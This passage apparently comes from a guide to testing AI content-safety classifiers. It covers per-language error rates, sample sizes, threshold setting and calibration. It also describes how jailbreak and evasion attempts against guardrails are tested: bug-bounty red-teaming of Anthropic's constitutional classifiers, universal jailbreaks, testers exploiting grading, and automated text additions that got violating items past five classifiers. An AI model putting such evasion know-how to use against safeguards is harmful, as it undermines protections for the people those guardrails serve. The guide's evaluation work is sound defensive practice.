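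Sixty responses are enough to detect a problem as large as Glider's. If the responses are treated as independent, 32 changes in 60 give a Wilson interval of 41% to 65%. But the testers ran Glider and FlowJudge only once, so some of the changes may be random variation that would also occur between two runs with the same policy. Only one person rated the responses, so nobody knows how often a second rater would have disagreed.

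The test also provides almost no information about miss rates, because only 7 of the 180 responses counted as violating when the human ratings were converted to yes-or-no verdicts. The GPT-5-nano guardrail flagged 29 responses under the English policy and 20 under the Farsi one. If the human rater was right, at least 22 of the English-policy flags and 13 of the Farsi-policy flags were false alarms. Finding out whether the guardrail would catch dangerous advice in Farsi would require a test with many more violating responses, including advice that looks harmless to an outsider, such as telling a political refugee to contact their home country's embassy.

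### Why knowledge scores are not enough

OpenAI publishes results for gpt-oss-safeguard in 14 languages on MMMLU, a human-translated version of a general-knowledge exam. At its highest reasoning setting, the larger model scored 85.3% in Spanish, 72.7% in Swahili and 60.2% in Yoruba. OpenAI says these results concern chatbot use and do not directly assess classification under a policy. The exam has no policy and no violating or permitted items, so it can't produce a miss rate or a false alarm rate.

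The 120b model scores higher than the 20b model on MMMLU, a knowledge test, in Swahili and Yoruba, two of the ten languages that Abdullahi and colleagues tested. But when the conversation and policy were both in an African language, the 20b model's average F1 was 26 points higher than the 120b model's. A high knowledge score in a language shows only that the model can probably read it, though a low score is still a reason to expect problems there.

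### A separate test for each language

The deployer should first decide what the policy means in each place, with help from people who know the local laws and customs. A native speaker should check any translation of the policy. At least two native speakers who understand the policy should then label the items independently. A translated item can be accurate and still make no sense as a local request, so both should be checked. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) used native speakers of Bengali, Chinese and Thai to check prompts for both.

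Most of the items should come from local users or writers, with matched violating and permitted messages on the same subjects. A smaller translated set lets the tester compare verdicts with English item by item. By the earlier calculation, an interval of about ±5 points around a recall of 95% takes 93 violating items, or 186 items per language with an equal number of permitted ones. A deployer who can't collect that many for every language can still begin with 30 ordinary, harmless messages in each. A classifier with HaloGuard's Hindi false alarm rate would flag about 20 of them, and one with a rate of 3% would flag about one. Passing this check doesn't establish a low false alarm rate, and the check doesn't measure misses.

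Anyone who uses a classifier to compare chatbots across languages also needs the classifier's error rates in each language. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), Llama Guard 3 1B flagged none of a chatbot's 75 English responses but 35 of 375 (9.3%) in five other languages. The study did not check the classifier's verdicts, so the chatbot may have been less safe in those languages, or all its responses may have been harmless and the classifier may have had a false alarm rate of about 9% outside English.

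Article 42 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish indicators of the accuracy and possible rate of error of their automated moderation for each official language of the member states. It applies to platforms that the European Commission has designated as very large, which means they have at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The Act itself doesn't specify how to calculate these indicators, so a platform might publish overall accuracy, which can be high even for a classifier that flags nothing in Finnish. The requirement also doesn't cover languages such as Arabic and Hindi, even if many of a platform's European users write in them.

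## Testing against people who try to evade the classifier

Recall on a fixed set is an average over that set, so the invented classifier's 95% counts each of the 300 violating items equally. Someone trying to evade the classifier chooses their own text, which need not resemble the average item, and can try another if the first is blocked. If they speak several languages, the recall that matters is the classifier's lowest among those languages.

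### How repeated tries add up

Suppose each try has a 5% chance of getting through and the tries are independent. The chance that the classifier blocks all k tries is 0.95^k, so the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95^k, or 64% for 20 tries. If the miss rate were 1%, the chance would be 18% for 20 tries and 63% for 100.

Real tries are rarely independent. If a person keeps sending nearly the same text, the classifier will probably keep returning the same result, so 20 tries are only slightly more likely to produce a pass than one. More generally, if the miss rate m differs between people but stays the same for all of one person's tries, the chance of at least one pass in k tries is 1 minus the average of (1 − m)^k across people. This is never higher than the chance for independent tries with the same average miss rate.

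Dependence between tries can also help the person trying to evade the classifier. Suppose again that all 15 misses in the invented corpus are in one category, where recall is therefore 40%. A person who needs a text from one particular category, picked at random, has a 1 in 12 chance of needing the weak one, so even 20 tries give them only about an 8% chance of a pass. A person who can use any category can try each one once, which gives them a 60% chance of a pass within 12 tries, compared with 46% if the tries were independent. Once they know which category is weak, each further try in it has a 60% chance of passing.

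An attacker who gets past a classifier once can do harm with an insult, but may need answers to many questions to carry out a complicated technical process. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic therefore tested for universal jailbreaks, meaning a single approach that gets detailed answers to the vast majority of forbidden questions in a field. In their simplified model of a process with many steps, an attacker has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. With ten independent steps, the chance of ten detailed answers would be 0.6%. A universal jailbreak removes this protection, because an approach that works on one question will probably work on the others.

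### Known attempts, automated variation and people who adapt

A fixed list of known attempts shows whether those attempts still work, so it is useful for regression testing, in which a developer reruns old failures after each change. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ran regression tests on jailbreaks from earlier testing periods and, separately, new rounds of automated attacks. OpenAI reports that, on its own cyber jailbreak evaluations, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are averages over a set that OpenAI chose, and they cover only the chatbot's own refusals, which are one layer of the defence. If a list consists of attempts that beat an older model, that model will necessarily do badly on it. Young's new prompts were previously unpublished, but they were also a fixed list, because nobody rewrote a prompt after a classifier had blocked it.

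In automated variation, a program generates new versions of known attempts, sometimes using a model's responses to decide which to develop further. This can cover far more cases than a list, but the result supports a claim only about the kinds of attempt the program can produce. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours searching automatically for universal jailbreaks. That is about 80 years on one chip, and it isn't comparable with hours of work by people.

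Human testers who see the classifier's responses and change their approach are the closest substitute for a determined attacker. Developers call this kind of testing red-teaming, a term they also use for the automated version. The results show how much effort these particular testers needed to evade the classifier under the conditions of the test.

### Automated attacks on five classifiers

For GuardSet-X, Kang and colleagues automatically added text to violating items to make classifiers let them through, and refined the additions using feedback from a model. They then tested five of the most advanced classifiers on the altered versions of items that all five had originally flagged. The table shows the share that each classifier let through, across eleven domains and parts of domains.

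| Classifier | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 19.8% | 3.6% | 35.6% |
| GPT-4o, used as a classifier | 64.5% | 33.2% | 99.1% |
| Aegis Defensive | 67.7% | 42.0% | 89.2% |
| MDJudge 2 | 77.6% | 52.9% | 97.0% |
| Granite Guardian 5B | 92.8% | 67.4% | 99.7% |

The test used only violating items that all five classifiers had caught before the text was added, so the added text caused the losses. The losses could be larger on other violating items, because these were easy enough for all five to catch.

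Scores on unaltered items did not predict these results. Granite Guardian 5B had the highest such F1 of all 19 classifiers in human resources and code generation, but let through 99% of the altered items in both. WildGuard's advantage can't be due simply to flagging more texts. In finance, the published F1 and recall imply that both classifiers had a false alarm rate of about 1% or less on unaltered items, yet WildGuard let through 3.6% of the altered items and Granite Guardian 84.2%.

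However, the test contained no altered permitted items. A classifier that flagged every text with unusual additions would score perfectly, so a deployer should also make the same kinds of change to permitted items and measure the false alarm rate on them. The result also depends on which model's feedback guided the changes, because attempts developed against one classifier may work less well on another.

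### Reading a report on adaptive testing

To interpret a result from human testing, a reader needs to know who the testers were, how long they worked, what access they had and what counted as success. The report should also give the false alarm rate at the same setting, because a classifier that blocks everything would pass any such test.

Sharma and colleagues describe all of these conditions, although they report refused traffic instead of a false alarm rate based on labelled items. Their prototype guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet against questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic invited 405 people to a bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders to find faults, and 183 actively took part. Participants knew how the system was built and had ten target questions. For most of the programme, they could submit their answers, learn which ones counted, and try again.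 An answer counted if it had at least half the detail of a typical answer from a model without safeguards.

None of the 113 reports showed success on all ten questions, and nine showed success on more than six. The researchers estimate that the testers spent 4,720 hours trying to evade the classifier, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical to deploy.

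The team then built a version focused on chemical weapons that refused 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the unguarded chatbot. This amounted to 19 more refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant. The new version reduced the success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but the bounty participants never attacked it. Claiming that thousands of hours of human testing failed to break a system that added only 0.38 percentage points of refusals would therefore combine results from two different systems.

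The success criterion can also distort the result. Sharma and colleagues found that the most successful testers mainly exploited the grading, which gave credit for long, technical answers that were often less useful than they looked. One report seemed to succeed on every question because of a deployment error, which a test of the classifier alone would have missed. The system kept showing users a short stretch of text after the classifier had flagged the answer.

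### What happened when more people tried

Anthropic opened a system with these classifiers to the public for a week in February 2025, with eight questions on chemical weapons. Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which shares the paper's title, reports that nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The post's figures of 339 participants and about 3,700 hours include only people who passed at least one level. In total, 13,960 people spent more than 10,000 hours, so the apparent effort behind one universal jailbreak depends heavily on which participants are counted.

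The result is compatible with the earlier failure to find a universal jailbreak. If every hour of testing had the same chance of success, the zero-error bound from the section on sample size would allow up to about one per 1,600 hours for the prototype. This calculation is rough because testers learn as they go. The public also had an easier task in one respect, because they could see from an automatic grader whether each answer was detailed enough.

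In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's next generation of classifiers. Their "exchange" classifier reads the prompt and response together. In a two-stage version, a classifier that needs little compute selects suspicious exchanges for a better one to check. The production system replaces the first classifier with a probe that reads the chatbot's internal activations. The researchers counted an attack as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight questions. The table gives exact Poisson intervals, calculated here from the published counts as if queries were independent.

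| System | High-risk attacks | Testers' queries | Attacks per 100,000 queries (95% interval) | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 (1.0–3.2) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 (0.1–3.2) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 (0.3–2.1) | 0.036% |
| Production | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 (0.01–2.8) | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production system without finding a universal jailbreak. Cunningham and colleagues call its robustness the strongest of the four, but the counts are too small to establish this. If the system were as vulnerable as the previous generation, a result at least this favourable would occur about 15% of the time. Pooling the three newer systems gives 8 attacks in 993,000 queries, less than half the previous generation's rate, which is somewhat better evidence of an improvement.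 However, the guarded chatbots, the questions and the rewards varied across tests, so the classifiers may not account for the whole difference.

The outcome also depended on who was testing. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system, but experts outside the programme did, with automated tools and substantial effort.

The low refusal rates are more convincing. Anthropic ran the production system on a month of live traffic without acting on its flags, and it flagged 0.05% of queries. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes this as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. Compared with the 0.073% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for their version of the previous generation, the drop is about a third.

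### Costs in the 2026 releases

Developers' reports from 2026 describe the same conflict between resisting attacks and answering harmless requests. OpenAI's cyber safeguards for GPT-5.6 Sol block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those for earlier models. OpenAI acknowledges that the safeguards can hinder harmless users and lets those users retry on a less capable model. OpenAI also reports that Astra handles unsafe requests more safely and refuses fewer harmless ones. Improving on both measures is better evidence than only blocking more attacks, which a developer could do by lowering the threshold.

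In September 2026, Anthropic said it had chosen a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers, which would continue to block some harmless requests. It reported fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch, but more frequent blocking than with Opus 5. It also said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak, which may be a different standard from a universal jailbreak. The harm from a false alarm also depends on what happens next. When Fable 5's cyber classifiers detect a cyber request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead, so a harmless user gets a weaker answer rather than none.

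### Why effort is worth measuring

No finite test can prove that a classifier is robust, because the next person may try something that no tester thought of. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) supports this objection, reporting that AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. Quartz (2026) later reported Anthropic's statement that neither AISI nor other testers had found one for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in thousands of hours of testing before launch. Safeguards may have improved, but this result is hard to compare with AISI's earlier ones without knowing each group's hours, access and success criterion.

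Even if every system eventually fails, the effort needed to break it can differ greatly. AISI needed 10 minutes to break the protection against biological misuse in one system and more than 7 hours for another released six months later. A system that takes experts a working day to break will stop many people who could have broken one that takes experts 10 minutes. The protection was often much weaker for other kinds of misuse, so a deployer can't assume that a result for biological weapons applies to fraud or harassment. More capable chatbots also don't reliably resist attacks better. In data from a public competition, AISI found that general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in robustness.

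The effort needed to find an attack is a poor guide to the effort needed to reuse it. AISI's 10-minute success used a publicly known vulnerability, while the 7-hour one required a new attack. Once an attack is public, how quickly the developer fixes the system may matter more than how long the attack took to find. OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again. A developer can publish how long each fix took and whether variations of the attack still worked afterwards. AISI points out that developers who release a model's weights can't fix the copies other people already hold.

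Testing can also measure the effect of adding layers of defence. Sharma and colleagues reran a sample of their testers' prompts against different defences. The prompts succeeded about 14% of the time with the chatbot's safety training alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers. How much a second layer helps depends on whether it misses the same texts as the first. If two layers each miss 5% and their errors are independent, only 0.25% of attempts pass both, and the chance that at least one of 20 independent tries succeeds is 5%, compared with 64% for a single layer. If they miss exactly the same texts, the second layer adds nothing. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe's scores were less closely related to an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores were to each other, and that combining the probe with a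 classifier worked best.

### A small adaptive test

A deployer can run a modest version of these tests. Suppose the invented betting company hires ten outsiders, gives them its policy and shows them the classifier's verdict after every try. Each has four hours to get a violating message through, and two reviewers confirm that any message that passes breaks the policy. If six testers succeed, the company should record the other four as "more than four hours", because averaging only the six successful times would make the classifier look easier to evade than it was.

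The company then repairs the classifier and reruns the six successful approaches, all of which now fail. That shows only that the repair works on known attempts, so the company hires ten new testers, of whom three succeed. This is weak evidence that the repair makes evasion harder, because the Wilson intervals for the success rates before and after the repair are 31% to 83% and 11% to 60%. The repair may have made little difference to people who adapt. False alarms on the same 1,000 permitted messages have risen from 20 to 60, which is clear evidence that the repair inconveniences customers.

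## Setting the threshold and deciding on deployment

Whether the betting company's repair was a good trade-off depends on how many errors of each kind the company can accept. It should write those limits down before seeing any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to treat whatever the classifier scored as good enough.

### Limits for each category

The limits can differ between categories. The company might accept a false alarm rate of 5% for self-harm, where a flag brings a trained staff member into the conversation, but only 1% for insults, where a flag blocks a customer's complaint. It might accept a miss rate of 5% for self-harm and 20% for insults. Suppose the company sets overall limits of 10% for misses and 3% for false alarms.

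Once the limits are fixed, the company can work out which of them the corpus is large enough to confirm. By the zero-error bound, confirming a miss rate of at most 5% requires 59 violating items with no misses, but each category has only 25. The corpus therefore can't confirm the self-harm limit, however well the classifier does.

Weighting each error by how bad it is helps to choose the limits. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) uses the formula R = (1 − π)f + πλm, where π is prevalence, f the false alarm rate, m the miss rate and λ the number of false alarms that are as bad as one miss. Flagging nothing gives R = πλ. In the invented traffic with one violating text per 1,000, a miss rate of 5% and a false alarm rate of 3%, blocking flagged texts is better than doing nothing only if λ is above about 32.

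### Choosing the threshold on separate items

The threshold that looks best on a small corpus partly reflects chance features of that corpus. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* describes this problem in medicine. In small samples from one population, the cutoff that looked best varied by chance, and its measured accuracy was too high. A tester should therefore choose the threshold on one set of items and report the error rates measured on another.

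Splitting the invented corpus in half would leave 150 violating items for the report and widen the interval for recall from about ±2.5 points to ±3.6. The company can avoid this by setting the threshold from a limit on false alarms, which requires only permitted items. It can collect those from ordinary traffic and keep the whole corpus for the report.

Even then, it shouldn't simply lower the threshold until the observed rate reaches the limit. Suppose it has 300 permitted messages for this purpose and wants a false alarm rate of at most 3%. If it picks the lowest threshold that flags no more than k of them, the chance that the true rate is above 3% is the chance of k or fewer successes in 300 independent trials with a success rate of 3%:

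| Flags allowed among 300 permitted messages | Chance that the true false alarm rate is above 3% |
|---|---|
| 9 | 59% |
| 8 | 45% |
| 3 | 2% |

Allowing 9 flags, exactly 3% of the messages, exceeds the limit more than half the time. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) gives the calculation behind the table, which the tester can use to choose k for an acceptable risk. *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) notes that the method needs a minimum sample size. For a limit of 3% and a 5% risk of exceeding it, the minimum is 99 permitted items, so a category with 25 can't have its own threshold at that limit and risk.

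The middle row corresponds to a weaker guarantee. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) gives each new text the value p = (1 + c) / (n + 1), where n is the number of permitted calibration items and c is the number of those items that score at least as high as the text. Flagging texts with p ≤ 0.03 keeps the false alarm rate within 3% on average over many calibration sets, but a particular set can produce a higher rate.

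Their tests on phishing emails show that stricter control of false alarms can reduce recall. With scores from Claude Sonnet 4, a threshold chosen on one set for a 1% false alarm rate gave 4.0% on another. The rule based on p gave 0.8%, but recall fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, recall fell from 88.7% to 56.4%, because the model returned only ten different scores and the next stricter threshold was much higher. The problem was even worse for a reasoning guardrail in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), which put 99.8% of its scores at zero or one and kept only about a tenth of its recall at a 1% false alarm rate. A deployer should check the distribution of scores before assuming that the threshold is adjustable.

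No rule for choosing the threshold helps if the calibration items are unlike the traffic. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set thresholds for a 5% false alarm rate on 200 curated instructions. On ToxicChat's prompts from real users, one jailbreak detector then had false alarm rates between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on which of four chatbots it monitored. Setting the threshold on other real prompts brought the rate close to 5%. But for one chatbot, Llama 2, average detection fell from 96.5% to 57.0%, because much of it had depended on a threshold that was too low for real users.

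*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) reports a similar failure. The thresholds were set to allow at most three false alarms among 192 legitimate calibration replies. On 192 new legitimate replies, they produced 15 false alarms for one model's replies and 69 for another's.

### Models that err in opposite directions

Hu, at the Illinois Institute of Technology, built Safety-Flag from seven public benchmarks, taking about 200 items from each, half of them harmful. Six general-purpose models acted as moderators on the same items:

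| Model | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Errors, all items | Errors, most confident half | Calibration error, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 13.6% | 4.4% | 12.5 → 3.8 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 27.2% | 7.5% | 17.3% | 8.4% | 16.9 → 3.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.1% | 26.1% | 20.5% | 8.4% | 19.4 → 5.1 points |
| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 10.2% | 25.5% | 12.0% | 19.8 → 3.5 points |
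| OLMo-2-7B | 9.8% | 54.1% | 32.2% | 24.7% | 12.5 → 4.8 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.8% | 7.7% | 46.4% | 33.2% | 36.8 → 11.8 points |

Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items, while OLMo-2-7B missed 54% of the harmful ones. These rates depend on the prompt as well as the model. When Hu swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", Llama's false alarm rate on XSTest fell from 97% to 33%. On a set of moral judgements, OLMo's miss rate fell from 80% to 2%, but its false alarm rate rose from 3% to 73%.

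Four dedicated safety classifiers had fewer false alarms than the average general model, but not always fewer misses. ShieldGemma wrongly flagged 3.8% of benign items and missed 50.2% of harmful ones. WildGuard wrongly flagged 13.1% and missed 10.9%, though one of the benchmarks overlaps with its training data.

Any comparison of classifiers should include the option of flagging nothing. When harmful content is rare, OLMo has the lowest cost of the six general models under the cost formula, but this is a poor reason to deploy it. In every combination of prevalence and error costs where OLMo ranks first, its published error rates give it a higher cost than flagging nothing. For example, at a prevalence of 5%, with both types of error weighted equally, OLMo costs about 0.12 per item and flagging nothing costs 0.05.

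### Confidence, temperature and abstention

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 90% of its verdicts at 90% confidence are correct. The usual summary measure is expected calibration error. To calculate it, the tester groups verdicts by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. Hu's six models averaged 94% confidence and were right 74% of the time.

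Temperature scaling corrects overconfidence with a single number, T. The method converts s, the model's probability that a text is harmful, to log-odds, ln(s / (1 − s)), divides by T and converts the result back to a probability. With Gemma's temperature of 6.2, a score of 99% becomes 68%. Hu fitted one temperature per model on half of the items and measured the effect on the other half, where calibration error fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

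Scaling doesn't change the order of the scores or any verdict made at a 50% threshold, so a model that missed half the harmful items at that threshold still misses them. It makes the score easier to interpret, but only where harmful items are as common as they were in the data used for fitting. If half the texts are harmful, a calibrated score of 80% means the odds are 4 to 1 that a text is harmful. If one text in 1,000 is harmful and nothing else differs, the same score means a probability of about 0.4%. Fitting T also takes labelled examples, and *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) notes that a deployer may not have them.

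With abstention, the classifier decides only the items it is confident about and leaves the rest to people. When Gemma left half the items to people, its error rate on the items it decided fell from 17.3% to 8.4%. OLMo's fell only from 32.2% to 24.7%, although OLMo had the joint lowest calibration error before scaling. Abstention works when a model is less confident on the items it gets wrong, which calibration error doesn't measure. Good classification doesn't guarantee this either. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers, but their confidence was less reliable.

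Reviewers' workload can also differ from the plan. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a confidence threshold chosen so that the classifier would decide at least 80% of items itself. On three unseen benchmarks, the classifier decided only 34% to 42%, so reviewers would have about three times the expected work. A version trained for better-calibrated confidence decided about three quarters of items.

Unfamiliar inputs can also make abstention worse at separating easy items from hard ones. In the image tests of *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), this happened as the images moved further from the training data. Abstention probably won't catch the betting company's missed requests for tips, because a classifier with no rule against them is unlikely to score them as uncertain.

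### A labelling budget for four domains and five languages

Suppose the company wants to claim a recall of at least 95% for bets, payments, identity checks and complaints, in each of five languages. This makes 20 combinations, or cells, and each needs its own violating items:

| Plan | Violating items per cell | Total | Chance that a cell passes if its true recall is 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| No miss allowed | 59 | 1,180 | 55% |
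| One miss allowed | 93 | 1,860 | 76% |
| No miss allowed, with 95% confidence in all 20 claims together | 117 | 2,340 | 31% |

The totals assume unrelated items, so paraphrases and translations of one prompt count for less. Even a classifier with 99% recall in every cell would pass, on average, in 11 of the 20 cells under the smallest plan, or 15 if the company allows one miss per cell. The chance of passing in all 20 is below 1% under any of the plans. A failed cell doesn't show that recall there is below 95%, but the company can't claim that it is above 95%.

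Luck can also produce false claims. If true recall were just under 95% in every cell, the chance of at least one cell passing with no misses on 59 items would be about 63%. The plan with 117 items per cell reduces that chance to 5%.

Permitted items are easier to find, so the company can collect more of them. With 200 per cell, or 4,000 in all, it can claim a false alarm rate below 5% in any cell with at most four false alarms. A cell with a true rate of 2% would pass 63% of the time. The 1,860 violating items bring the total to 5,860. If two people label every item and each spends a minute on it, labelling takes about 195 hours of work, not counting the time needed to write the violating items.

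If that is too much, the company can make fewer claims. With 24 violating items per cell, or 480 in all, each language has 96 and each domain has 120. That is enough to test each of the five languages and each of the four domains, allowing one miss in each test. The result for a language then describes an equal mix of the four domains. Zero misses in a single cell would show only that its miss rate is below about 12%.

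The company should decide which cells to merge before it sees the results, or it could hide a bad cell by merging it with a good one. Merging payments and identity checks makes sense if the same rules apply and customers write similar messages. The company should not merge Hindi with English, because HaloGuard treated them so differently. If the company can't find two native speakers to label a language, or a cell has very little traffic, it should make no claim about that cell and have people handle its messages.

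### Matching consequences to evidence

The company's response to a flag should depend on its evidence about false alarms, since those are the errors that affect innocent users. Evidence about misses matters most when the company wants to remove another safeguard.

| Consequence of a flag | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|
| Logging only | Permission to store the messages; no minimum score |
| Human review | An estimate of flags per day from real traffic, and enough reviewers |
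| Blocking with appeal | A false alarm rate whose upper bound is within the limit, for each language and use; staff who answer appeals quickly |
| Automatic blocking without appeal | A much stricter bound, such as 0.1%, which takes 2,995 permitted items without a false alarm |

Appeals correct only false alarms, because nobody appeals against a harmful message that got through. They also undercount false alarms, since some customers will leave instead of appealing.

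One classifier can trigger several of these consequences at different scores. Bista and colleagues clear an email automatically if p is above 0.10, send it to an analyst if p is between 0.01 and 0.10, and send it to a specialist if p is between 0.005 and 0.01. If p is 0.005 or less, the system blocks the email, and staff can reverse the block. If the calibration emails resemble the traffic, on average at most 10% of legitimate emails are blocked or sent to a person, and at most 0.5% are blocked. With n legitimate calibration emails, p can't be smaller than 1 / (n + 1), so the system needs at least 199 of them to block anything.

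### Events that require a new test

A test result applies to one classifier, one policy, one threshold and one kind of traffic.

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| Revised policy | Relabel the affected items and rescore; for a policy-reading classifier, also rerun the policy-change tests |
| New language or use | Test that cell with its own violating and permitted items |
| Retrained or updated classifier | Everything, including the threshold and the search for leaked items |
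| Changed chatbot | Collect and label new responses for an output guard; for a probe, also reset the threshold |
| New instructions to the classifier, or a new template around the text | Both error rates, on all items |

A change to the chatbot is easy to overlook because the classifier stays the same. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied probes that read a chatbot's internal activations. They set each threshold for a 1% false alarm rate, then replaced the underlying model. The false alarm rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons, and in the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The probe's AUROC fell by only 0.006 in that case, so a check of how well it ranked prompts would have missed the problem.

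In nine of the comparisons, resetting the threshold using 1,000 stored permitted prompts brought the average false alarm rate back to within 4% of its target. The deployer still needs violating items to check recall. After an update from one version of Mistral's chat model to the next, the false alarm rate fell, but recall also fell, from 73.8% to 36.5%.

Monitoring live traffic is too slow to replace these tests. *Available Guardrails* (2026) reports an experiment in which the correct answers changed for a small share of inputs while the inputs looked the same. Monitoring detected a 2.5% change of this kind within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

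### A one-page report

The form below uses the results for the invented betting company. It describes the classifier before the repair, with the gambling category switched off.

| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Classifier and threshold | Fixed-category input guard, version 1; developer's default threshold, not tuned on the test items |
| Policy and unit | The company's own policy; single customer messages |
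| Limits set in advance | Miss rate 10%, false alarm rate 3% |
| Corpus result under this policy | Recall 261 of 275 (95% interval 91.6% to 96.9%); false alarms at most 9 of 325 (1.5% to 5.2%) |
| Label check | Two people relabelled 120 random items; 92.5% agreement with the corpus, κ = 0.85 |
| Leakage | Comparison with unpublished twins suggests that leakage added about 6 points to recall |
| Live traffic, 10,000 messages | Estimated recall 44% (34% to 55%); false alarm rate 2.1% (1.8% to 2.4%); 350 flags, 150 of them correct |
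| Main cause of misses | Requests for betting tips, which no category covers |
| Languages | English only; translated tests found 60% recall in language A and 45% false alarms in language B |
| Evasion | 6 of 10 testers succeeded within four hours |
| Decision | Staff review flagged messages; all existing safeguards stay on |
| Supported claim | The false alarm rate on English traffic during the test was within the limit |
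| Unsupported claims | It catches 95% of violating messages; it catches betting tips; it meets the self-harm limit; it works in other languages; it withstands deliberate evasion |
| Test again when | The policy, classifier, threshold, languages or uses change |

The company could try blocking with appeal, but recall is too low for the classifier to replace any existing safeguard. The repaired version needs a separate form, and its false alarm rate of 6% (60 in 1,000 permitted messages) exceeds the 3% limit. Adding a rule against betting tips would change the classifier, so the company would have to repeat the live test before claiming that the rule works.
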